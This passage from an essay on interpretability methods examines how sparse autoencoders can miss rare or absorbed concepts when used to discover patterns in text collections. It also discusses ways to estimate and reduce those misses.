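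The other experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is more worrying for the use of SAEs in discovery. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, with frequencies ranging from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variation. TopK, the design HypotheSAEs uses, recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so it had missed the other directions because they were rare.

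Real concepts can be rare and important, like food poisoning in the Yelp reviews. The SAE found that one, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that it found other rare, important concepts.

### General latents that go silent

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a latent that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word was active instead. Since "short" always begins with S, an SAE can build "begins with S" into the direction for "short" and use one active latent instead of two. Training favours this because it keeps the number of active latents low. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. When they removed the "begins with S" component from the latent for "short", that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

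They reproduced absorption in a simulation where a general concept occurred in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. After training, the latent for the general concept stayed inactive whenever the specific concept was present, so it was active in only 20% of inputs. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

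Absorption can distort a comparison of corpora in two ways. Suppose an SAE has a latent for sport and one for football, and the sport latent does not activate on football articles. The table shows three invented collections of 1,000 news articles.

| | Collection A | Collection B | Collection C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles about sport | 250 | 250 | 400 |
| Of these, about football | 50 | 200 | 200 |
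| Articles with an active sport latent | 200 | 50 | 200 |

A and B have the same amount of sport, but judging by the latent, A appears to have 15 percentage points more. An LLM judge reading the articles would find sport in 25% of each and reject the hypothesis that A has more. C has 15 points more sport than A, but the latent is equally common in both, so the procedure would not propose this difference and the judge would never test it. The football latent would probably still lead to a true but narrower hypothesis.

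Max-pooling gives some protection for long documents, because an article that mentions football and tennis can activate the sport latent on the word "tennis". An SAE trained on embeddings of whole texts lacks this protection because it produces only one code per text. In an SAE with 512 latents, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found a latent for the prefix "a" that was active on 96% of examples with "ab" and 99% with "as". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent was active on only 24% and 39%, and separate latents for "ab" and "as" were active instead.

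The general latent recovered in much larger SAEs. The dip also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per text as the largest ones. Limiting active latents too strictly may therefore be a major cause of absorption, and analysts can loosen the limit.

### Texts that fit the label but not the latent

A latent can also miss matching texts when no more specific latent activates in its place. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones, without showing it a label. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. In an SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

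The failures were not due to poor passages, since people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Average sensitivity fell from 92–94% in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 85–87% in those with a million. These averages exclude rare latents and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the sample from the widest SAEs.

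Fidelity tests often fail to detect poor sensitivity, where a latent stays inactive on texts that contain its concept, because a small random sample of inactive texts will include few or no such cases. These misses mostly make an effect noisier if they are random, but can bias it if they are systematic. For example, a complaint latent that doesn't activate on sarcastic complaints will undercount complaints from a group that uses more sarcasm.

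Carlson notes that the published labels of pretrained SAEs are usually poor on data unlike the SAE's training data. One reason is that a latent can respond to several things, only some of which appear in the texts used to label it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg describe a latent that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and the Transformers robots. "Mathematical transformations" could be a good label for it in a collection of textbooks, but in film reviews the latent would mostly respond to mentions of the robots.

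### What the final test can catch

These faults don't refute Peng and colleagues' case for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. As long as a judge tests the stated concept on new texts, a faulty latent normally leads to a missed or wasted hypothesis rather than a false finding. On headlines, reviews and speeches, a quarter of the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs failed this test, which is a tolerable share. A true hypothesis also stays true even if the latent behind it never appears in another run.

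This defence depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge confirmed, for example, the mistaken hypothesis that LLaVA-Next's stray words were appeals to common knowledge. New texts would not have helped, because the stray words would appear there too. A person reading 20 of the texts that the judge marked positive would probably have noticed the mistake.

The defence also doesn't cover analyses that use activations directly, such as Carlson's method, in which a latent can pass the test for the wrong reason. In the invented example, the sport latent differs between A and B by more than ten standard errors. No correction for multiple testing would remove this result, because the latent really is less active in B. Scoring the label might not help either, because for 87.5% of the articles in A and B, the label "sport" would correctly predict whether the latent is active. Carlson requires only 75%.

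Carlson also argues that researchers are unlikely to get a desired result by trying several SAEs, because SAEs with different designs learn some of the same latents. The experiments with random seeds weaken this argument, since a large minority of latents, and sometimes most, change between runs. The error guarantee covers chance differences between samples of people but not the choice of SAE, so it would be worth repeating the analysis with a second SAE.

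Clustering, training-data selection and detectors built from latents all have the same weakness. If a developer uses latents to find gaps in a training set, an absorbed latent can make a common concept look absent. The developer would then pay for unnecessary examples. Retraining would show whether those examples helped, but for a cluster or a survey result, someone has to check the texts for the concept itself.

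### Measuring what the SAE missed

Held-out tests check only the hypotheses that were proposed, so they can't show how many true ones the SAE missed. An analyst can estimate how often it misses them by planting a known pattern in part of the corpus. For example, a language model could add a mild apology to 5%, 1% and 0.2% of the texts, mostly those with a low rating. If the procedure finds the apology at 5% and 1% but not at 0.2%, the analyst knows roughly how rare a concept of that kind can be before the SAE misses it. The SAE might miss a subtler concept even when it is more common, so it helps to plant several patterns.

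Repeated runs provide another estimate. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If two SAEs with different seeds each lead to 15 confirmed hypotheses, and nine are the same, the estimated total is

$$\frac{15 \times 15}{9} = 25$$

so each run found about 60% of them. This is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that the runs find hypotheses independently, whereas common concepts are easy for every SAE to learn and rare ones are hard for all of them. It also leaves out any concept that no SAE of this kind would represent.

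The analyst can look for such concepts by fitting one predictor to the dense embeddings and another to the judge's answers, then reading the held-out texts that only the first predicts correctly. These texts may share a property that no hypothesis mentions. If the analyst already suspects a particular concept, they can adapt the method of Tian and colleagues to check it. A language model writes pairs of texts that differ only in that concept, and the analyst looks for any latent that separates them. If there is none, the SAE could not have produced a hypothesis about that concept.

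### What the remedies achieve

Training several SAEs helps with instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the latents that recurred most often to initialise a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. But unstable latents tend to activate rarely, so keeping only the stable ones could discard the unexpected patterns that an analyst wants. For discovery, it may be better to keep every distinct latent from several runs and use the held-out test to decide which to trust, although this requires more tests.

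Relabelling latents with texts from the corpus under study can correct labels that don't fit the new material, and it improved some of Jiang and colleagues' retrieval results. Relabelling cannot make a latent respond to texts it misses, but a careful new label might show what the latent misses, for example by describing the sport latent as "sports other than football".

Nested (Matryoshka) SAEs should reduce absorption because training forces their first few latents to stay general, but they do not solve the other problems. Tian and colleagues found that their sensitivity also declines as they get wider. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, nesting helped the SAE recover slightly more medium-frequency directions, but it lost some of the most common ones and still found fewer than one in ten overall.
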